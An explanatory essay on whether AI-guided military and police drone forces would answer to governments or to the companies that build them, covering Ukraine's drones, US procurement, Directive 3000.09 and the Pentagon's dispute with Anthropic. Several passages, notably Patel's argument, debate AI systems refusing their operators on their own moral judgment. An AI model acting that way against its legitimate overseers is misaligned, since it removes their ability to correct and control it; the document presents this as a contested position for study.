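# Whether AI-controlled drone forces would answer to governments or to the companies that built them

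## What it means for a drone force to answer to someone

A drone force is a large group of uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles or vessels that a military or police service operates. Armed forces have flown drones by remote control for decades. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, they have bought far more of them, and software now does some of the work that pilots used to do. Private companies write much of that software and often maintain it after the sale, so a government can own its drones and still depend on those companies for how the drones behave.

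Here, a force answers to a person if that person can make it act, make it stop, or have it refuse somebody else's order. The chain of command usually holds all of these powers in an infantry battalion, but in a drone force different parties can hold them, and who holds each one depends a good deal on who built which part.

Control over drones already matters a great deal in Ukraine. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimates that drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, puts the share above 95 percent, as Thomas (2026) reported in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*. Both figures include drones of any kind, and a human still pilots each drone in a typical strike.

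### The parts and who supplies them

The airframe, which is the drone's body with its motors, battery and payload, is probably the easiest part to replace. Steven Boykey Sidley wrote in a column for the South African news outlet Daily Maverick that Ukraine had about ten drone makers before the war and now has several hundred, which made an estimated 4.5 million drones in 2025.

Autonomy software lets a drone navigate, coordinate with others or choose a target without a person steering it. It can be sold as a small add-on for another company's drone. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a navigation module for $50 to $100, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. Another Ukrainian company, NORDA Dynamics, works on algorithms that fly a drone the final stretch to its target in radio silence. The US Air Force has also separated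 software from airframe, on a much larger scale, in the contracts for its drone wingmen, uncrewed jets that are to fly beside crewed fighters.

A general-purpose AI model, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, is a different kind of product. Military staffs use these large trained systems for planning, intelligence and command work, usually on distant servers. The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic in 2026 concerned a model of this kind. A $50 drone navigation module doesn't contain one, so the quarrel is poor evidence about drones. Such models can still influence a drone force when they are used in design work. Poda (2026), in *How AI is fighting in the war in Ukraine*, relayed a report by Anthropic that Russian operators were handing whole espionage and weapons workflows to AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

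The communications link carries the pilot's commands to the drone and the camera picture back, by radio, by satellite, or along a fibre-optic cable that trails behind the drone. The link may belong to a company that has no other role in the weapon. Earlier in 2026, Russia lost access to Starlink, the satellite network of Elon Musk's SpaceX. It then relied more on mesh networks, in which nearby drones relay the signal to one another, according to The Strategist, the commentary site of an Australian defence institute.

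Command software sits above all of this, merging feeds from many sensors, showing commanders whose drone is where, and assigning tasks. Ukraine's version, Delta, began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in Donbas, and it now connects a force with around 400 types of drone. American command software is more fragmented. In March 2026 the Pentagon made Palantir's Maven Smart System a formal programme with its own place in the budget, but drone manufacturers also ship their own command software, such as Anduril's Lattice and AeroVironment's AV_Halo COMMAND. CSIS argues that the decision to kill is moving from the aircraft to this software. If that is right, a buyer who secures the airframes but only rents the command software has not secured the more important part of the force.

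### Four kinds of control

*Legal authority* is the right to give the order. A president, a minister or a commander holds it under a constitution or a statute.

*Contract terms* are what buyer and supplier have promised each other. Some suppliers insist on a usage policy, a list of things the customer may not do with the product. Governments tend to prefer an "all lawful uses" clause, which lets them use the product in any way the law permits.

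*Technical access* is the practical ability to change the system or switch it off. It belongs to whoever controls the passwords, servers, satellite link, keys that authenticate software updates, or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model).

*Trained behaviour* is how the software responds to an instruction because of how its developers made it. A general-purpose model may refuse a request that conflicts with its training. The equivalent in a guidance module is much cruder. The module locks on to the kinds of object its developers trained it to recognise and does not consider whether the order is lawful.

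Legal authority, contract rights, control of the software and control over how the AI model is trained can each lie with a different party. Suppose an interior minister orders police drones to follow the organisers of a banned march back to their homes. The minister has legal authority over the police, until a court rules otherwise. The drone maker's usage policy forbids tracking political gatherings, so the contract favours the maker. Another firm hosts the command software on its own servers and could suspend the police account that afternoon. The AI model that police analysts use to match faces with addresses refuses the task because a third company trained it to.

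Over an afternoon, the firm with the servers would probably get its way, unless the police can fly the drones by hand. Over a year, the balance shifts toward the state, which can legislate, prosecute, seize equipment or buy from somebody else, while the firm's strongest remedy is a lawsuit. The case is invented, but the gap between legal authority and access is real. Russian commanders had every right under Russian law to direct their own drones, but that did not keep Starlink available to them.

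### How much the drones do alone

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Very few drones met that definition in 2024. Bondar could identify only about 10,000 that definitely used AI guidance among the nearly two million that Kyiv put on contract that year, according to a study reported by Breaking Defense (2025), and those guided themselves only over the last 100 to 1,000 metres.

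That final approach has since become common. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that small first-person-view drones, which a pilot flies through a camera on the nose, got AI targeting on a large scale in 2025, and that fixed-wing drones with a range of around 150 miles followed in 2026. An army under fire is unlikely to reject AI targeting on principle, because a drone that can steer itself for the last kilometre can still hit its target after jamming breaks the radio link. The Decoder cites CSIS interviews in which hit rates rose from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. War Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal, gives a higher starting rate of 30–50 percent and about the same final rate.

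People still do most of the rest. According to CSIS, a typical strike by one first-person-view drone takes three to six people: a pilot, an operator who watches the sensor and jamming feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to attack. Ground robots need people too, since CSIS describes them as dependent on a continuous link to an operator. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has claimed that they carried out more than 20,000 missions over three months of 2026, including a successful attack without any human soldiers, as Newsday reported, but that presumably means without soldiers at the scene. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer with Ukraine's National Guard called the present stage "task-level autonomy", which seems about right.

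The evidence on Russian drones is less clear. Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine has changed* (2026) says the V2U, a strike drone that Ukrainian forces intercepted in October 2025, identifies and selects targets independently, and that the newer Geran-4 can do much the same. In a CSIS paper, Bondar and Mande write that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, though Russia is the closest, but later in the same paper they write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. These statements could both be true if the drones can operate autonomously but seldom do, or do so badly. No public count exists that would settle the matter.

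Ukrainian reporting from the autumn of 2026 is also divided. *Без GPS і постійного зв'язку* (2026), from the Kyiv news agency УНН, concluded in September that AI cannot yet fully replace the operator. A month later Kuzakov and Martyshchenko, in *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, a Radio Svoboda feature whose title means "Found it, hit it, now without an operator", quoted someone who marvelled that the AI detects a target from a kilometre away and homes in on it before a person has noticed anything. This goes well beyond a lock that a pilot sets by hand, but is still some way short of a drone that decides where to hunt. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, thinks a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones is plausible within a few years. Kakissis (2026) reported in *How AI drones are influencing the course of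 the Ukraine war* that Zelenskyy has warned AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

Even the modest autonomy of 2026 changes who can control a drone. AI guidance removes the need for a link between drone and operator, as RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, points out, so jamming the link doesn't stop the drone. But commanders also use that link to call off an attack. Once a drone is flying without one, neither the ministry nor the manufacturer can reach it, and only those who wrote its software and those who launched it have had any say in what it does.

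### The comparison with soldiers

An army of people limits what its leaders can do in a way that no procurement contract does. American soldiers swear to support and defend the Constitution. Military law requires them to obey lawful orders and refuse orders to commit obvious crimes, though most never face that choice. A leader who wants to turn an army on a parliament or a crowd needs the cooperation of thousands of people, some of whom will have relatives in the crowd, and any of them can stall, leak the plan, desert or refuse.

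Drones are not bound by an oath, and copies of one program respond to the same instruction in much the same way. Whoever can alter the program therefore in effect controls every drone that runs it, without having to persuade soldiers one by one. But drones also do not mutiny, loot or sell their fuel, so an elected government that faces disloyal officers might reasonably prefer them. Whether this obedience is desirable depends on who gives the orders.

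At the Ukrainian crew sizes of three to six people per strike, a hundred simultaneous strikes would involve roughly 300 to 600 people, each of whom has a chance to object. If software let one operator supervise all hundred drones, the number of people who know the target could fall to a handful. Others would still have to charge the batteries, fit the explosives and carry the drones to the launch site. They could refuse too, but they might not know what the drones would attack.

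Some drone pilots oppose giving up that judgement. Danylo, a drone pilot in Ukraine's 108th Territorial Defense Brigade, told War Room that AI may help with targeting only after a human has identified the threat. Vasyl, of the 128th Mountain Assault Brigade, argued that nobody should trust algorithms with human lives. Two pilots are too few to show what most pilots think, but full autonomy would remove the human check they describe.

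### The American build-up

The United States is some way behind Ukraine in drone numbers and is spending heavily to catch up. It buys small drones mainly through the $1.1 billion Drone Dominance Program, which selects cheap one-way attack drones in competitive trials that the Pentagon calls Gauntlets. The first Gauntlet led to orders for about 30,000 drones. In the second, military operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 models from 19 companies, and the department now plans to buy about 60,000 more drones from the top performers, which include Neros, Perennial Autonomy, Skycutter and ORQA US (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*). Ukraine's factories could make 60,000 drones in about five days at their 2025 rate. The program's goal is more than 200,000 drones by 2027.

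Deliveries lag behind those plans and orders. The department says the programme has sent thousands of robotic systems to the Middle East, according to *Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech* (2026), a summary of its press release.

In a speech on 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command led by a four-star officer, as Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*. It would be a combatant command, a headquarters that directs forces from several services, but with "service-like authorities", which suggests powers over buying and training that normally stay with the individual services. The Pentagon has asked for $74 billion for drone and counter-drone technology, according to Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026). About $54 billion of that is for the Defense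 Autonomous Warfare Group, an existing Pentagon body that had previously received about $226 million, according to the law-firm blog Inside Government Contracts.

In the same speech, Hegseth named Musk, Palmer Luckey and the former House speaker Newt Gingrich as the leaders of Project Meridian, a Pentagon study of the future of warfare. Musk runs the company that owns Starlink. Luckey founded Anduril, which sells both drones and the Lattice command software. So two of the people advising the government on its future drone force have built businesses that supply parts of one, which already slightly blurs the distinction between the government and the companies.

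The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. According to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, a Pentagon memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the target for initial operational capability, the point at which a new unit can begin to do its job, and promises President Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January. A new combatant command of this type also needs a statute. Getting one may not be difficult, since House or Senate staff were already describing a similar four-star command to reporters in June, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*. If Congress passes nothing, the memo's two signatories write, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", so some of the command's powers could rest on the decision of one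 cabinet member.

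## The case that government alone should command

Supporters of this view hold that elected leaders and the officers under them must control armed force. A company may decline to sell to the military, but after a sale it should have no say in how soldiers lawfully use the product. The most prominent supporter is the Trump administration, whose officials have argued for this view mostly in the quarrel over Anthropic's Claude, but the principle applies at least as well to drones.

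### The argument from democratic command

Voters can remove a president, Congress can refuse to pay for a war, and a court-martial can try an officer. The head of a software company answers to a board and investors, whom the public cannot vote out. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a post that Fox News (2026) quoted in April that "military authority and operational control" belong to the president and the department, "not a tech company". The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, takes the same position. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, its senior fellow Joel Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but objected to a company that embeds itself in military systems and keeps "a private veto over lawful operations".

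The argument also has supporters outside the administration. In Open Forum's *Gods and demons*, David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute argues that a democratic state has a legitimacy no company can have, because it exists to serve all its people and is accountable to them. Sam Altman, whose company OpenAI sells to the Pentagon, has some sympathy for this view. Wroe quotes him as writing that it might be better if building artificial general intelligence "were a government project".

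Planning is also harder for commanders if a vendor can restrict their weapons. In a court brief supporting the government, Thayer's institute argued that a vendor's ability to withhold, alter or put conditions on a critical technology can be an operational risk even if the vendor never intends sabotage. Suppose a brigade plans to clear a town with 200 drones, and the firm behind the targeting software forbids its use near civilians. The brigade believes the civilians have left, but the firm isn't sure. If the firm can suspend the account based on its own reading of the rule, the commander must either keep a second system ready or ask the firm's permission, which means telling it about the attack in advance.

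The need to plan is a strong argument against remote cut-offs but a much weaker one against written limits. A brigade that knows about a fixed rule when it signs the contract can plan around it, for instance by buying a different drone for the forbidden task, but it can't plan around a supplier that interprets the rule during the battle and can enforce its interpretation. To reject written limits as well, supporters of government-only command have to rely on the argument about accountability.

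The clearest proposal for drones comes from Bondar and Mande at CSIS, who want the US military to own the software that coordinates its drones, though private firms would still build it. They think this software is as unsuited to private ownership as the nuclear arsenal. They argue that government ownership would protect it from the decisions of chief executives and from allies who refuse to deal with a particular vendor.

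### The "any lawful use" policy

Hegseth made this view policy on 9 January 2026, in an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. He told the under secretary for acquisition to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. He also required the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

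The strategy covers more than contract terms. Hegseth tried to govern models' trained behaviour by barring those with "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with truthful answers. He also told programme managers who buy AI to insist on open interfaces, documented well enough for another firm to connect its own product without the main contractor's help. That would give the department more technical access and make suppliers easier to replace.

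Another of Hegseth's orders works in the opposite direction. He wants the military to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for future purchases. A department that adopts new models that quickly needs vendors to keep supplying them, and has only weeks to find out how each one behaves. Hegseth openly accepted this tradeoff, writing that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

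It is less clear how much of a drone force the clause covers. The clause applies to contracts for "AI services", which plainly include a subscription to a general-purpose model. Buying a drone with guidance software already installed looks more like a hardware purchase, and the strategy includes no instructions for contracting officers on how to treat it.

### How the state can compel a supplier

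The government's simplest remedy is to end the contract. Under standard federal contracts, it can do so for its own convenience, though it must pay for work already done, and the contractor must keep working while a dispute is settled. Many prototype deals for drones and AI use more flexible agreements, which may leave out those clauses.

The government can also exclude a firm from future work. It can do this on security grounds by designating the firm a supply chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation's use against Anthropic in September 2026, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Denying security clearances can achieve much the same result less publicly. A firm needs a facility clearance, and its engineers need personal ones, before they can work on classified systems. The executive branch grants both, and judges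 rarely question its refusals.

Besides punishing or replacing a supplier, the government can make one deliver under the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War. The Act lets the president require a company to accept a government order and fill it ahead of other customers' orders. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The Act also shields a company from lawsuits if obeying makes it late with private deliveries. Other parts of the Act let the government pay for new production capacity and demand information from industry. Trump used the Act in 2020 to get ventilators from General Motors.

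The Act came up again in February 2026, when the Pentagon threatened to use it in an ultimatum to Anthropic (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*). Hegseth chose the designation instead. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the designation treats a company's product as too risky to use and the Act treats it as too important to do without.

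Using the Act to change a product, rather than to get more of it, would be legally doubtful. Under the Commerce Department's rules for priority orders, a company may turn down an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that a model without its usual limits was a different product on different terms. The government could have replied that the model was the same and only the contract differed. No court appears to have settled the question.

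The Act also does not allow the president to take over the company. An early version included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. In 1952, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills without authority from Congress.

For a drone force, the Act is most useful for obtaining drones in quantity. It could give the army priority on an order for 50,000 airframes. But if officials wanted targeting software that skipped the operator's confirmation, and the firm had never written any, the officials would probably need engineers willing to write it or another firm.

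None of these remedies would restore a suspended service on the night of an attack, which is the danger the planning argument is about. A government that takes that argument seriously needs its own copy of the software on its own machines, because the legal power to punish a supplier is a poor substitute.

### Who decides what is lawful

How strict an "any lawful use" clause is depends on who decides what is lawful, and people who work for the government decide first. Commanders consult military lawyers. On contested questions, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel writes opinions that the rest of the executive branch treats as binding.

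That office has found it legal for the US military to attack boats from South America that the administration alleges are carrying drugs. Tim Cushing, a columnist at Techdirt, thinks the killings look more like murder than national defence. Cushing is a polemicist, but the problem exists even if he is wrong about the boats. A drone supplier that had signed an "any lawful use" clause could object to such a strike only by claiming that the government had misread the law, and a court would probably not rule on that before the next strike.

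Officials reply that the law already forbids what the companies fear. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. On weapons he described only the department's present wishes, because no US statute bans autonomous weapons, although a Pentagon directive limits them.

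### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The revision did not change what *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) calls the directive's core. Designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, a summary in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies, the weapons must pass testing, and people must be able to step in if one behaves in unintended ways. Senior officials must also approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive that review when the military need is urgent.

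"The directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system," Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the 2023 revision, told reporters including Breaking Defense. It also does not define an appropriate level of judgment. An officer who concludes that a valley contains only enemy tanks, and then sends in drones that pick out tanks on their own, has arguably exercised enough judgment.

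The directive may also be about to change. On 5 June 2026 Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update it and ordered a review every year after that. There is no public sign of a finished rewrite, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. CSIS wants the new version to cover the command software that assigns targets as well as the drones that hit them, while Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for a lighter revision. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) worried more about haste. A week after the signing, he wrote to ask Hegseth how the department would reduce the risks if the rewrite shortened testing or limited the judgment of commanders and operators.

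Hegseth's January strategy never mentions the human-judgment rule, so Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) overstates the case in saying the strategy "apparently removed" it. But Hegseth did order officials to align all existing AI policy with the strategy, and he set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The rule is in Directive 3000.09, which is not a statute, so the board could apparently waive it for a particular drone without anyone rewriting the directive.

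A defense secretary can therefore loosen the rules on autonomous weapons without a vote in Congress. If a drone's software can already choose a target, and only policy makes it wait for an operator's approval, then removing that step would only require changing a setting.

The department also struggles to follow its own guidance. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) covers an October study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Officials told the auditors that AI weapons and projects did not always closely follow the Pentagon's AI guidelines. The study included target-recognition weapons, so this evidence is more relevant to drones than anything from the quarrel over Claude.

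### Courts and Congress as the check

Thoughtful supporters of government command argue that courts and legislatures, not vendors, should set limits on the executive. Thayer attacked an August ruling in Anthropic's favour but agreed with the judge that national security "cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review". Some critics of the administration also want legislators to set limits. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) calls for including them in the annual defence bill.

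Supporters of government command are right that the rules for drone forces should come from law. A statute binds every supplier and every defense secretary, while a usage policy binds only one company's customers and lasts only as long as the company wants it to. Without such a statute, an obedient drone force would serve a reckless leader as readily as a careful one. So far, neither Congress nor the courts have done much to set these rules.

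American courts tend to stay out of decisions about whom to attack abroad. After a 2012 drone strike killed two men in Yemen, their family asked a court to declare the strike unlawful. In *bin Ali Jaber v. United States* (2017), the federal appeals court in Washington dismissed the suit, holding that such decisions belong to the elected branches. Judge Janice Rogers Brown wrote the court's opinion and a separate one doubting that Congress was providing the oversight that judges could not. Courts are more willing to act inside the United States, where people under surveillance or attack can usually invoke constitutional rights, so they are a stronger check on police drones than on drones at war.

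Congress has so far mostly asked for information. The defence act for 2026 has a section on notifying legislators of waivers under Directive 3000.09. A notice lets them object, but it doesn't stop the waiver. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*, the section also adds legal reviews to an earlier provision on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed much more for 2027 (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Its June draft would write the directive's review process and the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. Human operators would have to be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the weapon would have to keep records of how it selected targets. The Pentagon would log failures and near misses. The draft would also forbid using AI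 for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not forbid using AI to choose nuclear targets, but a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. The draft's protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in other Democratic proposals.

The committee urged the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons. Most of the text came from two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and Republicans accepted it. Enforcement would fall largely to the Pentagon's testing office, whose budget the administration wants to cut by two-thirds.

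The draft is also hard to apply to AI-guided drones of the kind Ukraine flies, which nobody can call off once jamming has cut the link. Either the law would ban such drones, which the Pentagon would resist, or officials would decide that an operator who could intervene until the link broke had supervised the drone enough. The second seems more likely, and it would let the department's lawyers decide much of what the rule means.

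The House committee's version told the Pentagon to update its own directive with many of the same issues in mind, but left the details to the department. Both chambers released text of the bill on 8 December, and differences remained, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). If the final act follows the House approach, Hegseth or his successor will still be able to decide how much human judgment is appropriate.

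## The case that developers should keep some limits on use

Some people want the companies that build military AI to keep a few limits on its use as long as one cabinet member can decide how much human judgment a weapon needs. They think a developer may sell to the armed forces and still rule out certain uses in the contract. Some stress that the developer knows where its system is unreliable, and others that the law has not caught up with what AI makes possible. A more ambitious argument is that a company's refusal can restrain a government once machines have replaced soldiers who might have refused orders.

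Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made all three arguments. He and most of his supporters had general-purpose models like Claude in mind, so only part of what they say applies to the software inside a drone.

### What the maker knows about its system

In late February 2026 the Pentagon was threatening to drop Anthropic unless it accepted "any lawful use". Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, replied that frontier AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He called the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital and thought fully autonomous ones might one day prove critical too. He had offered the department joint research on reliability, but it had not accepted.

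More than 30 Google and OpenAI employees supported Anthropic in a court brief on 9 March. They wrote that today's best systems "cannot safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting" (quoted in Newswav's *OpenAI and Google workers back Anthropic in legal battle with US government*). Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, was one of them. These employees build competing models and had no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic, though they share its interest in setting terms for customers.

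A maker's knowledge matters more with trained systems than it did with older weapons. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) contrasts trained systems with the Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems, which follow fixed if-then rules that engineers can trace after an accident. A trained system has no such rules, and its behaviour is hard to predict in conditions unlike its training data. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* compares the problem with self-driving cars. Waymo collected millions of miles of driving data and its cars still work only in carefully mapped places, while nobody has collected equivalent data for Claude or ChatGPT on a battlefield.

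The same reasoning applies to a drone's guidance module. A firm that trained its module on Russian armour in Ukrainian fields knows that the module was not trained on fishing harbours, but the navy that buys it may not know this.

But this knowledge gives developers a better case for warning the military than for vetoing a use. A commander warned that a module misidentifies one vehicle in ten may still prefer it to a pilot whose radio link the enemy is jamming. Irpan (2026), in *Why I Signed The Amicus Brief for Anthropic v Department of War*, opposes fully autonomous weapons but allows one possible exception, defending against an incoming missile that a human couldn't shoot down in time. Amodei answers that Anthropic will not knowingly sell a product that endangers troops and civilians. That is a good reason to decline a sale, but it weakens as the product improves, and newer models have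 already replaced the ones he was describing.

The argument may also count against uses that Anthropic allows. Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objects that company "red lines" distract from the real problem, which is that generative models make things up. Models can do this just as easily when they advise a human who chooses the targets. Anthropic sells Claude for operational planning and intelligence analysis, and a tired officer approving a long list of suggested targets may not catch the false ones.

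### What the law does not yet cover

Anthropic's other prohibition is on mass domestic surveillance. Pentagon officials replied that such surveillance is already illegal, but much of it is legal. Amodei pointed out that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life.

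Even if the surveillance programmes that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013 recorded everyone's conversations, the government didn't have enough staff to pay attention to them, as Dorf on Law's *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance* (2026) points out. Until recently, this shortage of staff protected most people. With AI, an agency could search all the messages in a large database and give each citizen a "presumed loyalty" score, an example from Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*.

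In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates what it would cost for AI to monitor all of the roughly 100 million surveillance cameras in the United States. If a model looked at one frame from each camera every ten seconds, at 1,000 tokens (the units of data that models process) per frame and 10 cents per million tokens, this would cost about $30 billion a year. Patel expects the price to fall tenfold annually, which would bring the total to $300 million within two years. The estimate leaves out the cost of getting the footage, and prices may not fall that steadily, but a government could afford this unless the estimate is very far off. Police drones would add cameras that can follow people.

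Patel slightly overstates the legal gap when he writes that Americans have no constitutional protection for data they share with companies. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for long-term location records from a phone carrier. Agencies have not treated that requirement as applying when they buy similar data from a broker.

The case for developers' limits is a case for a stopgap until Congress acts, because the obvious remedy is a new law. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Anthropic and the Pentagon*, argue that if the public finds the military's plans unacceptable, it should restrict them by law rather than rely on the Pentagon or the company to act in its interest. Many of Anthropic's allies agree. Gizmodo's *Former Military Officials, Academics, and Tech Policy Leaders Denounce Pentagon's Tactics* reports that more than two dozen former officials,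 academics and technology experts asked Congress for rules on both surveillance and autonomous weapons.

When a company writes limits as a stopgap, they protect only the people it chose to protect. A promise not to spy on Americans, for example, does not protect an Iranian family from a drone strike. Human rights groups told the court that Anthropic's limits were much too weak. In Tech Justice Law's *TJL & Human Rights Organizations File Brief in Anthropic v. DOW* (2026), the lawyer Maddy Batt objects that the limits permit mass surveillance of non-citizens in the United States and mass civilian deaths abroad.

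### Refusal when machines replace soldiers

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that the need for willing soldiers limits even dictators, and that autonomous weapons could remove that limit. His main fear is that too few "fingers on the button" would let one person or a handful run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. In March he warned that a single leader might control ten million drones (Business Today, *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10-million drone army*, 2026). No such army exists, and a typical drone strike in Ukraine still takes several people.

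Limits set by suppliers matter because people still have to build, update and run the drones, and many of those people work for private companies. If a company refuses to make a drone that fires without an operator's approval, a leader who wants one has to find another company or persuade soldiers to approve the strikes.

Patel expects AI to make up 99 percent of the workforce within 20 years, including soldiers and police, and asks whether it should obey the user, the developer, the law or its own sense of right and wrong. He wants AI systems to have some robust morality of their own, because human disobedience has prevented disasters. In 1989, East German border guards declined to shoot people crossing the Berlin Wall. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a warning of American missiles to be false and did not pass it on to his superiors. Patel admits that "one person's virtue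 is another person's misalignment". He would prefer that companies train models on different sets of values and let customers choose among them, an idea he credits to Amodei.

That answer does little for the people a drone force might attack. The government is the customer, and one planning repression would choose the most obedient model available. Patel's examples also involve individuals on the spot who could see what was happening. Neither refusal came from the firm that made the rifles or the radar. A supplier decides in advance about whole categories of use, and may never learn that its drones are over a particular public square. Its few executives are also easier to pressure than an army. Patel himself lists some means of pressure, including permits for the power stations that data centres need, antitrust cases, and government contracts with the firms that supply Anthropic's chips and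 funding.

Amodei has since put less weight on companies. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposes that a court or legal review panel could be able to use an "off switch" for autonomous weapons, or that developers could train the weapons to respond to legitimate oversight. He would ban the use of these weapons inside the United States, by police as well as soldiers. He also worries that AI will soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies. On this view, a supplier's refusal is one check among several, and probably not the strongest.

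### Two ways of writing a limit

Anthropic asked for two flat prohibitions, on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Amodei writes in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that these covered "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making", so Anthropic would not approve or reject individual missions. According to an unnamed person familiar with the talks, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026), the Pentagon offered to include some of Anthropic's language, but Anthropic thought the department could still set the restrictions aside when it saw a need.

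OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a different arrangement on 27 February, hours after the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. The company published excerpts from the agreement in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The department may use the system "for all lawful purposes". It "will not be used to independently direct autonomous weapons", but only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

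That condition greatly weakens the prohibition, which applies only where some rule requires human control. No US statute bans autonomous weapons, and officials can comply with Directive 3000.09 without controlling each attack.

OpenAI says the contract locks in current laws and policies, so a later, looser directive would not loosen the agreement. The published excerpts only partly support this. A sentence about testing cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023, but the clause on human control refers only to "Department policy", with no date. Other parts of the contract may settle the point, but OpenAI did not release them with the excerpts. The White House ordered a rewrite of the directive in June, and the undated clause could be read as referring to the new version.

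The surveillance terms changed within days. The original text barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information but would still have left location, browsing and financial data from brokers available, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal*. After a public backlash, Altman negotiated an amendment and announced it on 2 March, before it was formally signed. Under the new text, the system must not be "intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. The department accepted that this rules out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with commercially acquired personal data. Altman said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA could not use the service without a further change to the contract.

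On paper, this addresses the data-broker problem that Amodei had raised. But the ban opens with the words "Consistent with applicable laws". These could mean that the parties ban domestic surveillance, as the law also does, or that the ban goes only as far as the law does and so adds nothing. The government would presumably prefer the narrower reading, and it has stretched the meaning of legal terms before. As Patel recalls, the NSA once justified collecting Americans' phone records in bulk by claiming that all of them were "relevant" to investigations.

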